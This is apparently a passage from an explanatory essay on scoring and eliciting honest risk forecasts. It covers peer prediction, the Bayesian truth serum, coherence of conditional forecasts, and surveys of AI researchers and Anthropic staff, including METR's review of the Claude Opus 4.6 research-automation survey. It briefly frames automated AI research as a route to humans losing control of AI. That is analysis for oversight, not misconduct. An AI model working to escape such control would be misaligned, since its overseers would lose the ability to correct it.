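In the safety-test example, the surveyor asks each employee whether they learned of an incident, then enters a forecast on their behalf of the chance that a colleague will say yes. The forecast is 30% if the employee says yes and 22% if they say no, and its squared loss determines the employee's payment. When the colleague is honest, an employee who has learned of an incident does best by saying yes, because 30% is their actual probability that the colleague will say yes. Lying reduces their expected payment by (0.30 − 0.22)² times the payment scale, or about $6 at a scale of $1,000.

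The surveyor learns what each person saw and can then calculate the posterior mean. Unlike averaging, this pools the evidence correctly, so two reports of incidents give 50%. But the surveyor has to know the prior and how often incidents occur in each case, and everyone has to interpret the evidence in the same way. If the whole staff has come to see a certain kind of failure as normal, they will honestly report that no incident occurred.

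Collusion also earns each employee about $132 more than honesty. If they all say no, each one's loss is 0.22², or about 0.05, compared with an average of about 0.18 if they all tell the truth. Nobody gains by defecting alone, since a single yes would increase that person's loss to 0.09.

In an experiment by Gao and others that Lehmann reviews, people playing a simple version of peer prediction over many rounds quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. A group with fixed pay answered more truthfully. The experiment favoured fixed pay, because displaying the possible payments made cheating easy and telling the truth took no effort. Even so, a company that paid its staff through peer prediction could do worse than one that simply asked them.

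### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the surveyor to know the prior. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. A respondent who chooses answer k receives

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who chose answer j.
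- yⱼ is this respondent's prediction of that share.
- ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of it.
- α is a positive number that sets the weight of the predictions.

The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the question is whether the risk is above 10%, everyone predicts that 15% will say yes, and 25% do. Those who said yes receive ln(25/15), or 0.51, from the first term, and those who said no receive ln(75/85), or −0.13.

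This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. For example, an employee who has learned of an incident thinks 30% of colleagues have too, but expects their average prediction of that share to be only about 24%. The employee therefore expects "yes" to be, in Neyman's phrase, surprisingly popular, and does best by answering "yes" if everyone else is honest.

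The truth serum elicits a choice between categories, so the surveyor learns from the question about 10% only which side of 10% each respondent's posterior mean is on. The method also needs many respondents, although later versions work with two or three. It assumes that all respondents started from the same prior, but Lehmann notes that published data often show people with very different priors. It also doesn't protect against a shared bias, because people who are all sincerely wrong are scored as if they were right.

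Respondents can also collude here. With α = 1 the scores add up to zero, so honest respondents receive zero on average. If a group agrees to say no and to predict that everyone will say no, each member also receives zero, without having to think about the question.

In most tests of the truth serum, researchers did not explain how it works. They only told participants that honest answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This often works. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Another group, told that honesty would pay, said 47%. In a study of votes to fund a public good, 40% voted yes when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the same message reduced the hypothetical share only to 66%.

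These experiments mostly test whether people believe the message. Unlike a proper score, the truth serum guarantees that honesty maximizes a respondent's expected score only if the other respondents are honest and the assumptions hold, so Lehmann regards the message as potentially deceptive. Staff who build machine learning systems might well look up the formula. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann could not yet recommend any for use in policy or business.

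### Questions that resolve sooner

Karger and colleagues suggest supplementing reciprocal scoring with questions about early-warning signs, which are events whose outcomes will be known soon and that should be more likely if the long-run catastrophe is coming. Squared loss works normally on these questions as long as the forecasts don't influence the events.

A respondent might put the chance of a serious incident in the next six months at 30%, and the risk of catastrophe at 10% if there is one and 1% if there isn't. Together these imply an overall risk of 3.7%, which should match the respondent's direct answer to the catastrophe question. The surveyor can score the 30% after six months, when most of the staff will still work there and the money will still be worth something to them. The surveyor has to take the 10% and the 1% on trust until the catastrophe question resolves, and most of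 the disagreement about AI risk is about those two numbers.

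## Estimates that contradict each other

In the early-warning example, the respondent's three answers imply an overall risk of 3.7%. If the surveyor asks for the overall risk directly, the answer may be quite different, because few people calculate it from their other answers. If the answers contradict each other, no single distribution fits them all, so the respondent has no single mean to report and the proof that squared loss elicits the mean doesn't apply.

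### How three answers fix a fourth

Let A be the event that AI companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, and let X be a catastrophe by the end of 2028. P(X | A) is the probability of X on the supposition that A happens. Coherent answers must satisfy

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

Suppose a respondent gives these four answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will companies automate AI research? | 50% |
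| Will there be a catastrophe if they do? | 20% |
| Will there be a catastrophe if they don't? | 2% |
| Will there be a catastrophe? | 5% |

The respondent's estimates imply that in 1,000 situations like this one, companies automate research in 500, and 100 of those end in catastrophe. Ten of the other 500 also end in catastrophe. That makes 110 catastrophes in 1,000 situations, or 11%, but the respondent's direct answer is 5%.

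The respondent could remove the contradiction by raising the overall risk to 11%, lowering the chance of automation to about 17%, or lowering the risk given automation to 8%. Changing only the risk without automation wouldn't work, because the chance of automation and the risk given automation already imply an overall risk of at least 10%. Squared loss doesn't determine which answer to change. The best report for the overall risk is 5% if the respondent relies on the belief behind that answer, and 11% if they rely on the beliefs behind the other three.

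The same rule holds for means. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model will be ready by June, and expects a mean speed-up of 3 if it is and 1.5 if it isn't. Their overall mean must be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. Medians don't combine this way. If the respondent were certain of the speed-up in each case, their overall median would be 3.

The check is weak when the respondent thinks A is very unlikely. If P(A) is 0.1%, changing P(X | A) from 0 to 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk, so almost any answer to the conditional question will pass.

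### A bet the respondent must lose

*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2023) describes de Finetti's two tests of whether a set of beliefs is coherent. The first uses bets. A person who gives an event a probability of 5% must be willing to buy or sell, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. For a conditional forecast, the seller refunds the price if the condition fails. The beliefs are incoherent if someone can combine such bets so that the person loses money whatever happens.

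The respondent with the four answers should accept all of these trades:

- They sell a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, for $5.
- They buy a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, for $20, with a refund if companies don't automate research.
- They buy a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, for $2, with a refund if companies do automate research.
- They buy a ticket that pays $18 if companies automate research, for $9.

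The respondent has now paid out $26 more than they received. If there is a catastrophe, they collect $100 on whichever conditional ticket is still in force and owe $100 on the ticket they sold, so these payments cancel. If companies automate research, the respondent gets a $2 refund and $18 from the last ticket. If companies don't, they get a $20 refund. Either way, they receive $20 and end up $6 poorer. The $6 loss is the gap between 11% and 5% on a $100 ticket.

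### A set of answers that always scores better

De Finetti's second test uses the squared penalty described earlier. Beliefs are incoherent if some other set of answers would have a smaller total penalty whatever happens. He proved that the two tests agree. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014), he also recognised that only the penalty gives people a reason to state their real beliefs. Someone who names prices for bets may be able to guess which side the other person will take and adjust the price accordingly, but a squared penalty involves no other bettor.

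A simpler contradiction shows why the second test works. Suppose an employee puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and the chance of no catastrophe at 60%. We can plot these answers as the point (0.3, 0.6). The perfect forecast is (1, 0) if the catastrophe happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the total squared loss is the squared distance from the employee's point to the perfect forecast.

Coherent pairs add up to 100%, so they lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The employee's point is off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.35, 0.65). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving the estimates there brings them closer to every point on the line, including both perfect forecasts. The loss falls from 0.85 to 0.845 if the catastrophe happens and from 0.25 to 0.245 if it doesn't.

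*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that, under any continuous strictly proper score, including the logarithmic one, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a smaller total penalty in every possible outcome. No other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. The proof follows the same geometry, with the Bregman divergence in place of the squared distance.

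Predd and colleagues cover only forecasts without conditions. *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) extends the result to conditional forecasts, which receive no penalty when the condition fails. It requires the score to be bounded as well as continuous, and squared loss on yes-or-no questions is both. Continuity matters because the paper cites a discontinuous, strictly proper score under which no coherent forecast does at least as well as a particular incoherent one in every outcome. *Coherent conditional previsions and proper scoring rules* (Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo) extends the result to conditional means.

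This theorem implies that some set of answers has a lower total squared loss than the respondent's 50%, 20%, 2% and 5% in all four possible outcomes. One such set, in the same order, is 49.3%, 16.6%, 0.3% and 8.4%, which is coherent apart from rounding. The table gives the total squared loss over the four questions, and each row counts only one of the two conditional forecasts.

| Outcome | Loss for the respondent's answers | Loss for the alternative |
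|---|---|---|
| Automation and catastrophe | 1.7925 | 1.7917 |
| Automation, no catastrophe | 0.2925 | 0.2917 |
| Catastrophe without automation | 2.1129 | 2.0761 |
| Neither | 0.2529 | 0.2501 |

In the first row, for example, the respondent's loss is 0.5² for automation, 0.8² for the conditional forecast and 0.95² for the overall forecast.

At a payment scale of $1,000, the alternative saves the respondent 84 cents in either of the first two outcomes, about $37 in the third and about $2.80 in the last. Even a risk-averse respondent would be better off with the alternative, because it costs less in every outcome. But the savings are so small that few people would check their arithmetic to get them.

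### The better set is not the respondent's real belief

Many other sets of estimates also beat the original answers, so the alternative may not be what the respondent would have said after thinking more carefully. One such set is 49.5%, 16.7%, 0% and 8.3%, which rules out a catastrophe without automation. The respondent would probably reject that set, because they think such a catastrophe has a 2% chance.

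The natural corrections, however, are not guaranteed to score better. If the respondent raises the overall risk from 5% to 11% and leaves the other answers alone, their loss is larger than before whenever there is no catastrophe. If they instead lower the chance of automation to 17%, their loss is larger whenever companies automate research. A respondent who thinks the problem through will probably choose something close to one of these corrections, and will be right to do so if it matches their beliefs. The theorem proves only that no single probability distribution makes all four original answers the best reports.

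A different score could also favour different replacements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses this as an objection to using such theorems to argue that rational people must have coherent beliefs. The correction also changes all four numbers without any new information about the risk, which gives a surveyor a more practical reason not to replace anyone's answers automatically.

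In practice the surveyor would score each question separately, and the respondent would answer each one as it came. On the direct question, they would minimise the penalty by reporting the probability that comes to mind, 5%, and they would do the same on the other three. Scoring therefore elicits each belief as the question frames it, and the contradiction remains. A surveyor who asks only one of the questions will not learn that the respondent would have contradicted that answer on another.

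### Beliefs that are ranges

Some people would reply that they don't have a probability as exact as 5%. They might say the risk is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and that they have no reason to prefer one number in that range. Unlike the earlier respondent, who gave equal weight to 0.1% and 20% and could average them, these people have no weights to average with.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, represent such a belief as a set of probability distributions. A person with this kind of belief definitely prefers one report to another only if it has the better expected score under every distribution in the set. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the expected squared loss of reporting r is

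p × (1 − 2r) + r²

Reporting 25% is worse than reporting 20%, because its expected loss is larger for every p from 1% to 20%. But reporting 5% is better than reporting 15% if p is 1% and worse if p is 20%, so the respondent can't rank them. The same is true of any two different reports between 1% and 20%.

The respondent's answer then depends on how they handle the indecision. Someone who minimizes their worst-case expected loss will report 20%, because the expected loss of any report below 50% is largest if the right probability is at the top of the range. Someone who minimizes their largest possible distance from the right probability will report the midpoint, 10.5%. Two employees with identical beliefs can therefore honestly give answers that differ by about a factor of two.

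Answers can also look contradictory because a respondent has ranges in mind. Suppose they think the chance of automation is between 15% and 50%, the risk with automation is between 8% and 20%, and the risk without it is 2%. The overall risk is then between 2.9% and 11%. If they answer 50%, 20% and 2%, and then 5% for the overall risk, each answer is consistent with their beliefs, but these are the same four answers that looked contradictory before. Asking for ranges would reveal that their beliefs don't contradict each other.

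Asking for a range does not give the respondent a reason to report it truthfully. Earlier researchers proved that no strictly proper score of the usual kind exists for such beliefs. Singh and colleagues get around this by involving whoever will use the forecast. The surveyor explains how it will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging or by preparing for the worst case, and the respondent uses the same rule to choose between reports. A respondent who knew the exact rule could exploit it, so the surveyor announces only the odds of using each rule, then picks one at random using those odds. Singh and colleagues prove that this can make truthful reporting strictly the best choice.

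The method might suit a regulator that has a fixed rule for acting on uncertain forecasts. It would be hard to use with ordinary staff, who would have to judge their prospects by the surveyor's rule instead of their own. An unscored question about the range is much simpler, and would at least separate respondents who have no exact number from those who have made a mistake.

### Updating that doesn't follow Bayes' rule

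Estimates given at different times can also contradict each other. A respondent might say that the risk would be 20% if companies automated AI research, then say 8% after companies have done so. By Bayes' rule, the second answer should also be 20% if the respondent has learned nothing else relevant.

Squared loss elicits the mean of what the respondent believes when they answer, however they came to believe it. Calling that the posterior mean assumes that they updated by Bayes' rule. Suppose a respondent with a 10% prior hears of the incident from the earlier example, which should raise their probability to 25%, but they panic and raise it to 60%. Reporting 60% then minimises their expected loss, and a surveyor who shares their prior will infer that the evidence favours the risk by 13.5 to one instead of three to one.

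Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, Bayes' rule is the only way of updating that gives the best expected accuracy, judged by the person's beliefs before the evidence arrives. The earlier example of 1,000 situations illustrates this. Reporting 25% after an incident and about 5% otherwise has a mean squared error of 0.083. Reporting 60% after an incident and about 5% otherwise has an error of 0.112, which is worse than the 0.090 from ignoring the test and always reporting 10%. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) extends the defence of Bayes' rule by appealing to guaranteed accuracy instead of expected accuracy.

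These arguments apply to a plan made before the evidence arrives, and such a plan can cover only evidence the person anticipated. If AI company staff see a model do something nobody had thought of, they have no earlier conditional forecast to apply. They may reasonably conclude that their old probabilities rested on a poor understanding of the problem. A surveyor who compares an old conditional forecast with a new answer should therefore ask what else the respondent has learned before treating the difference as an error.

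### Contradiction is not evidence of lying

A dishonest respondent can easily give coherent answers. Suppose someone believes the coherent set of 50%, 20%, 2% and 11%, and wants the company's risk to look low. They can report 50%, 8%, 1% and 4.5%, which is also coherent. If a risk-averse respondent's payment depends on the total loss over all the questions, their best set of answers won't match their beliefs, but it will always be coherent, because otherwise another set would pay more in every outcome.

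An honest respondent, meanwhile, can give contradictory estimates by answering four questions quickly. Contradictions would be better evidence of shading if the company published only the overall risk, since a careless liar might then shade that answer and leave the others alone. By the outside-stake formula, a stake of just $1.20 per percentage point would move the overall answer from 11% to 5% at a payment scale of $1,000. But the liar's four answers would then be 50%, 20%, 2% and 5%, the same as those of the honest but muddled respondent.

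Showing respondents the figure their other answers imply would help the honest ones correct themselves, but it would also help the dishonest ones make their answers consistent. One compromise is to collect all the answers first, then show each respondent the implied figure and let them revise. The surveyor keeps both versions to see who changed which number. This would take a few minutes per person and wouldn't require anyone to guess at motives. Respondents can still have reasons to favour one branch of a conditional question over the other.

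Passing the check is also weak evidence of accuracy. A respondent passes by putting the chance of automation at 50%, the risk at 90% with automation and 80% without it, and the overall risk at 85%. A respondent who answers 1% to every question also passes.

### Contradictions in surveys of AI researchers

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers answering the main extinction question gave a median probability of 5% that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Researchers answering a narrower question gave a median of 10% that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would do so. The mean was also higher for the narrower question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so a coherent person can't give the narrower question a higher probability.

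Each researcher saw only one wording, so the result doesn't show that any individual was incoherent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey speculated about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The comparison between the two wordings suggests that specifying one might have raised the estimates.

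Nearly everyone in the same survey was given a third question. Respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad was 9.0%. Each respondent also answered one of the extinction questions, whose means ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%.

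The 9.0% should be the higher figure, since it covers every extremely bad outcome and assumes that the most powerful kind of AI exists. If every respondent's estimates had followed this order, the means would have too, so many respondents must have contradicted themselves or read the questions differently from each other. Some may think that humanity could be disempowered without an extremely bad outcome, or that a weaker AI could cause extinction. The format may also have mattered, because people asked to divide 100% among several outcomes tend to give each one some share.

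Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions took the perspective of someone worried about extinction, and that some told respondents to assume machine intelligence that not every researcher thinks is certain to arrive. Answers to the second kind of question are conditional forecasts. If a researcher puts the chance of such machines at 60% and the risk given those machines at 5%, the risk from them is 3%. A headline that gives 5% as the researchers' estimate of the risk leaves out the chance that the machines don't arrive.

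The contradictions over dates were even larger. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps of more than 60 years.

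Grace and colleagues offer some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so its answers are conditional forecasts. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, came after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Neither difference seems likely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

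Even the question format changed the date for tasks. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. Both questions were about the same distribution, so a surveyor who scored the answers properly would still get two different distributions from similar people. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

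In a study by Karger and others, two ways of asking college graduates about existential risk from AI gave answers nearly a million times apart. The lower answers came from people who had seen example odds for other rare events. AI company staff are more used to numbers, and those who work on risk have thought about these questions before, so the way the question is asked would probably affect their answers less. A surveyor can easily test this by giving two versions of the question to random halves of the staff.

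### The LEAP conditional forecasts of 2026

The LEAP panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, according to Murphy and colleagues. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about global catastrophes caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians:

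| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasts for both branches are more informative than a single overall figure. Two experts who both put the overall risk at 5% may disagree about how fast AI will progress, how dangerous rapid progress would be, or both. The two columns isolate the second question. The forecasts also conflict sharply with the view that speed makes little difference, since the median is five times higher under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than 12 times higher for 2030.

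The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median estimate is 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for catastrophes caused by AI. These medians are consistent, since the first category includes the second. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, then took the median, which was 67% for rapid progress and about 30% for slow progress. Dividing one median by the other can give a different result, although for rapid progress it also gives 67%.

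The table can't be turned into an overall risk by using LEAP's earlier figure of 23% for the rapid scenario as P(A), because the 23%, as explained earlier, is a share of panelists, not a probability. The calculation would be 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8% by 2100, and it would also treat the moderate scenario as if it were the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel's previous survey asked when rapid progress would arrive, so the institute may be able to combine the answers for each expert who took part in both surveys.

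It should do this person by person, because medians can contradict each other even if nobody does. Suppose three employees give these answers, all of them coherent:

| | Automation | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | 50% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Second employee | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Third employee | 80% | 40% | 1% | 32.2% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 2% | 5% |

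The medians are the four contradictory answers from the start of this section. A reader who saw only the last row might conclude that the staff couldn't reason about probability.

Averages of conditional forecasts have the same problem, but a surveyor can avoid it by asking for the probability of each combination of events, such as automation together with a catastrophe. If each respondent's answers are coherent, their averages will be too. In the example, the average chance of a catastrophe is 12.7% with automation and 1.0% without it, counting each combination as a joint event, which adds up to the average overall risk of 13.7%. These questions also resolve whether or not companies automate research, so the surveyor can score every answer.

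## What surveys of AI company staff have shown

AI companies usually survey far fewer people than the LEAP panel includes, and they ask simpler questions. Even so, Anthropic based a formal judgement about catastrophic risk on one such survey, and METR's review of that survey showed what went wrong.

### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the automation of research as a danger in itself, because it could speed up technical progress so much that power shifts abruptly or people lose control of AI. Anthropic used the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher, which it calls L4, as a proxy for the ability to automate research, because a model that can't do that job can't automate all of the company's research.

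Automated tests no longer showed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an L4's job. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one research set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an L4.

The company therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 technical employees described earlier, which asked whether the model could replace an L4 within three months. The question allowed for better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work. Anthropic had also surveyed staff about the previous model, Opus 4.5. For the new survey, it included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users.

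Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. Respondents said it couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

This summary omitted that five of the 16 had first chosen an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from the company that one of the five never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

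Outsiders had already objected to the first round of answers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, pointed out that only 11 of the 16 respondents had given a clear answer, and warned of "groupthink and professional/social pressure".

### METR's verdict and the premises

METR published its review in May 2026. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important scientific field.

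METR graded each flaw as minor, significant or critical. It graded none as critical, but says some would have been critical without the outside evidence. The table also shows where each flaw affects the argument that squared loss elicits the mean.

| Flaw | METR's grade | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer was "<50% chance" | Significant | There is no number r to score |
| Staff are probably poorly calibrated about AI's effect on their work | Significant | No premise, since this is honest error |
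| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant | No premise, since the question was about the wrong quantity |
| Title and opening line named the survey's purpose | Minor | Nothing else depends on the report |
| Only people with high answers got a follow-up | Minor | Nothing else depends on the report |
| The key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" | Minor | The respondent has one coherent distribution |
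| Only 16 people answered | Minor | No premise, since this is sampling error |

Another flaw, which METR didn't grade separately, violates the assumption that X is well defined. If several respondents really were forecasting a different threshold, their answers were about a different X. The question was also about what the model could become with more work, which nobody can find out unless someone does that work.

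The "<50%" option was the most serious problem, because it did not distinguish a belief of 2% from one of 45%. Anthropic could also have scored written percentages. With a payment scale of $1,000, if the answer turned out to be no, someone who wrote 2% would lose 40 cents and someone who wrote 45% would lose $202.50.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the fourth of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which set how strictly the company must protect a model. The opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", so respondents knew which answer would create more work and possibly delay. A small scoring payment cannot outweigh that kind of outside stake. METR doesn't think it was inappropriate to mention the purpose. Staff at a company that runs such a survey before every major release would guess it anyway. Neutral wording is easy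 to use, though, and the label on the key question was harder to defend because respondents could see from it which answer the company expected.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard. But checking only the high answers produces a bias even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 believe that the chance is above 50%, and a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then tick a high answer, three of them by mistake. If the company talks to those six and corrects the mistakes, three high answers remain, because it never talks to the fourth believer, who ticked the low box. Talking to everyone would give the right number, four. The one-sided check still comes closer than no check, but every mistake it leaves makes the risk look smaller.

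The small sample is a weakness, but it wouldn't have mattered much if the 16 had written down numbers and the question had been clear. If a tenth of all technical staff thought the chance was above 50%, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 18% of the time.

METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. The access details matter because some respondents had used earlier versions of Opus 4.6, from before training finished. METR also suggested tracking measures that would change before full automation, such as spending on research inputs and the efficiency of the company's algorithms.

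### How much faster?

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI raises their productivity, and their estimates have risen quickly. In one early survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. The 16 people in the February survey estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much output. In March 2026, the company surveyed 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI.

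These surveys covered different people and different models, so their results don't form a clear trend. The February estimates were lower than those from surveys of the heaviest users, which suggests that the choice of respondents has a large effect on the estimates.

The March question was better specified than most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, not those they took on only because AI made them easy. The company still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because it thought many respondents had not considered the possible biases or the subtleties of the definition. It also cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

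Anthropic was equally cautious about a measure that didn't depend on opinion. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity.

### Redwood Research's 1.55

The fourfold figure in the system card for Mythos Preview probably came from the same poll. In response to it, Redwood Research guessed that the real figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The guess is for "serial labor acceleration", Redwood's name for the reading of the fourfold figure described earlier, in which employees magically work faster without AI. Redwood describes its confidence and precision as low, and does not derive the number from measurements.

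Its case rests mostly on what a true fourfold gain would imply. In Redwood's rough model, research speeds up by the labour factor raised to the power 0.55, because experiments also need computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. A factor of four gives

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which staff productivity doesn't affect. Overall progress would then be

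2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast as before. That would be close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration, and Redwood says it would bring forward its median date for AI that can automate coding from four years away to about 1.3. At 1.55, the same model makes progress only about 18% faster.

The exponent is uncertain. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would mean that four times the labour makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what it observed, while in Redwood's model it would take only a little over fivefold. One possible explanation is that the fourfold figure doesn't measure what Redwood means by acceleration.

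Two respondents could honestly report different speedups from the same AI tools. Suppose AI makes coding four times as fast, and coding used to take half of a researcher's week. The other half takes as long as before, so a week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 weeks, and the researcher is 1.6 times as fast overall. A respondent thinking mainly about code would answer 4, and one thinking about the whole week would answer 1.6.

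Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, which suggests that human attention limits how much the agents can achieve.

Other company figures are hard to convert into a speed-up factor. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that AI led 26% of its research and development, and that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Redwood had already warned that the share of work done by AI is hard to convert into a speed-up, partly because people spend time learning what to tell the AI.

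METR wants more respondents, while Redwood would rather hear from the few employees who understand the definitions and have thought about forecasting. Redwood's advice seems better for speed-up factors. If the typical employee believes the factor is 4 and it is really 1.55, surveying ten times as many people would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 4.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

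METR's doubts about calibration come from a randomised trial it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for forecasts, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

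The developers had no obvious reason to flatter the AI tools, and they had just done the work themselves. They were simply wrong.

Two kinds of error can separate a report from the truth. If r is the report, μ the respondent's mean belief and θ the value that measurement would give, then

r − θ = (r − μ) + (μ − θ)

The first term is misreporting, and squared loss works by penalizing it. The second is miscalibration, which scoring can reduce only by making respondents think harder or, over many questions, by showing them their mistakes. The kind of error a respondent has made can't be identified from the scores alone.

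A surveyor can try to detect misreporting by paying a randomly chosen half of the respondents for accuracy. The incentive is strong on a speed-up question. At a payment scale of $1,000, a respondent who expects a speed-up of 1.5 but reports 4 would lose $6,250 on average compared with reporting 1.5. If the paid and unpaid halves gave the same answers, misreporting would be unlikely to explain them. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI company staff.

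The trial also suggests a way to correct for miscalibration. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the March median of 4 by the same factor gives about 2.7. This is only a rough guide, because the trial involved different people and much weaker tools, and a correction needs to be estimated from the staff who answered the survey.

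METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. With AI, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most.

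Survey answers about AI's speed-up factor are getting harder to score as AI improves. Measuring the factor requires some people to work without AI, and they become less willing to do so as AI helps them more.

### What the August report relied on

By August 2026 Anthropic had stronger models, including Model 2, which it kept for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) said that the company now saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the threshold as AI doubling the pace of progress, and says that reaching it may be an early warning but doesn't prove that the danger has arrived.

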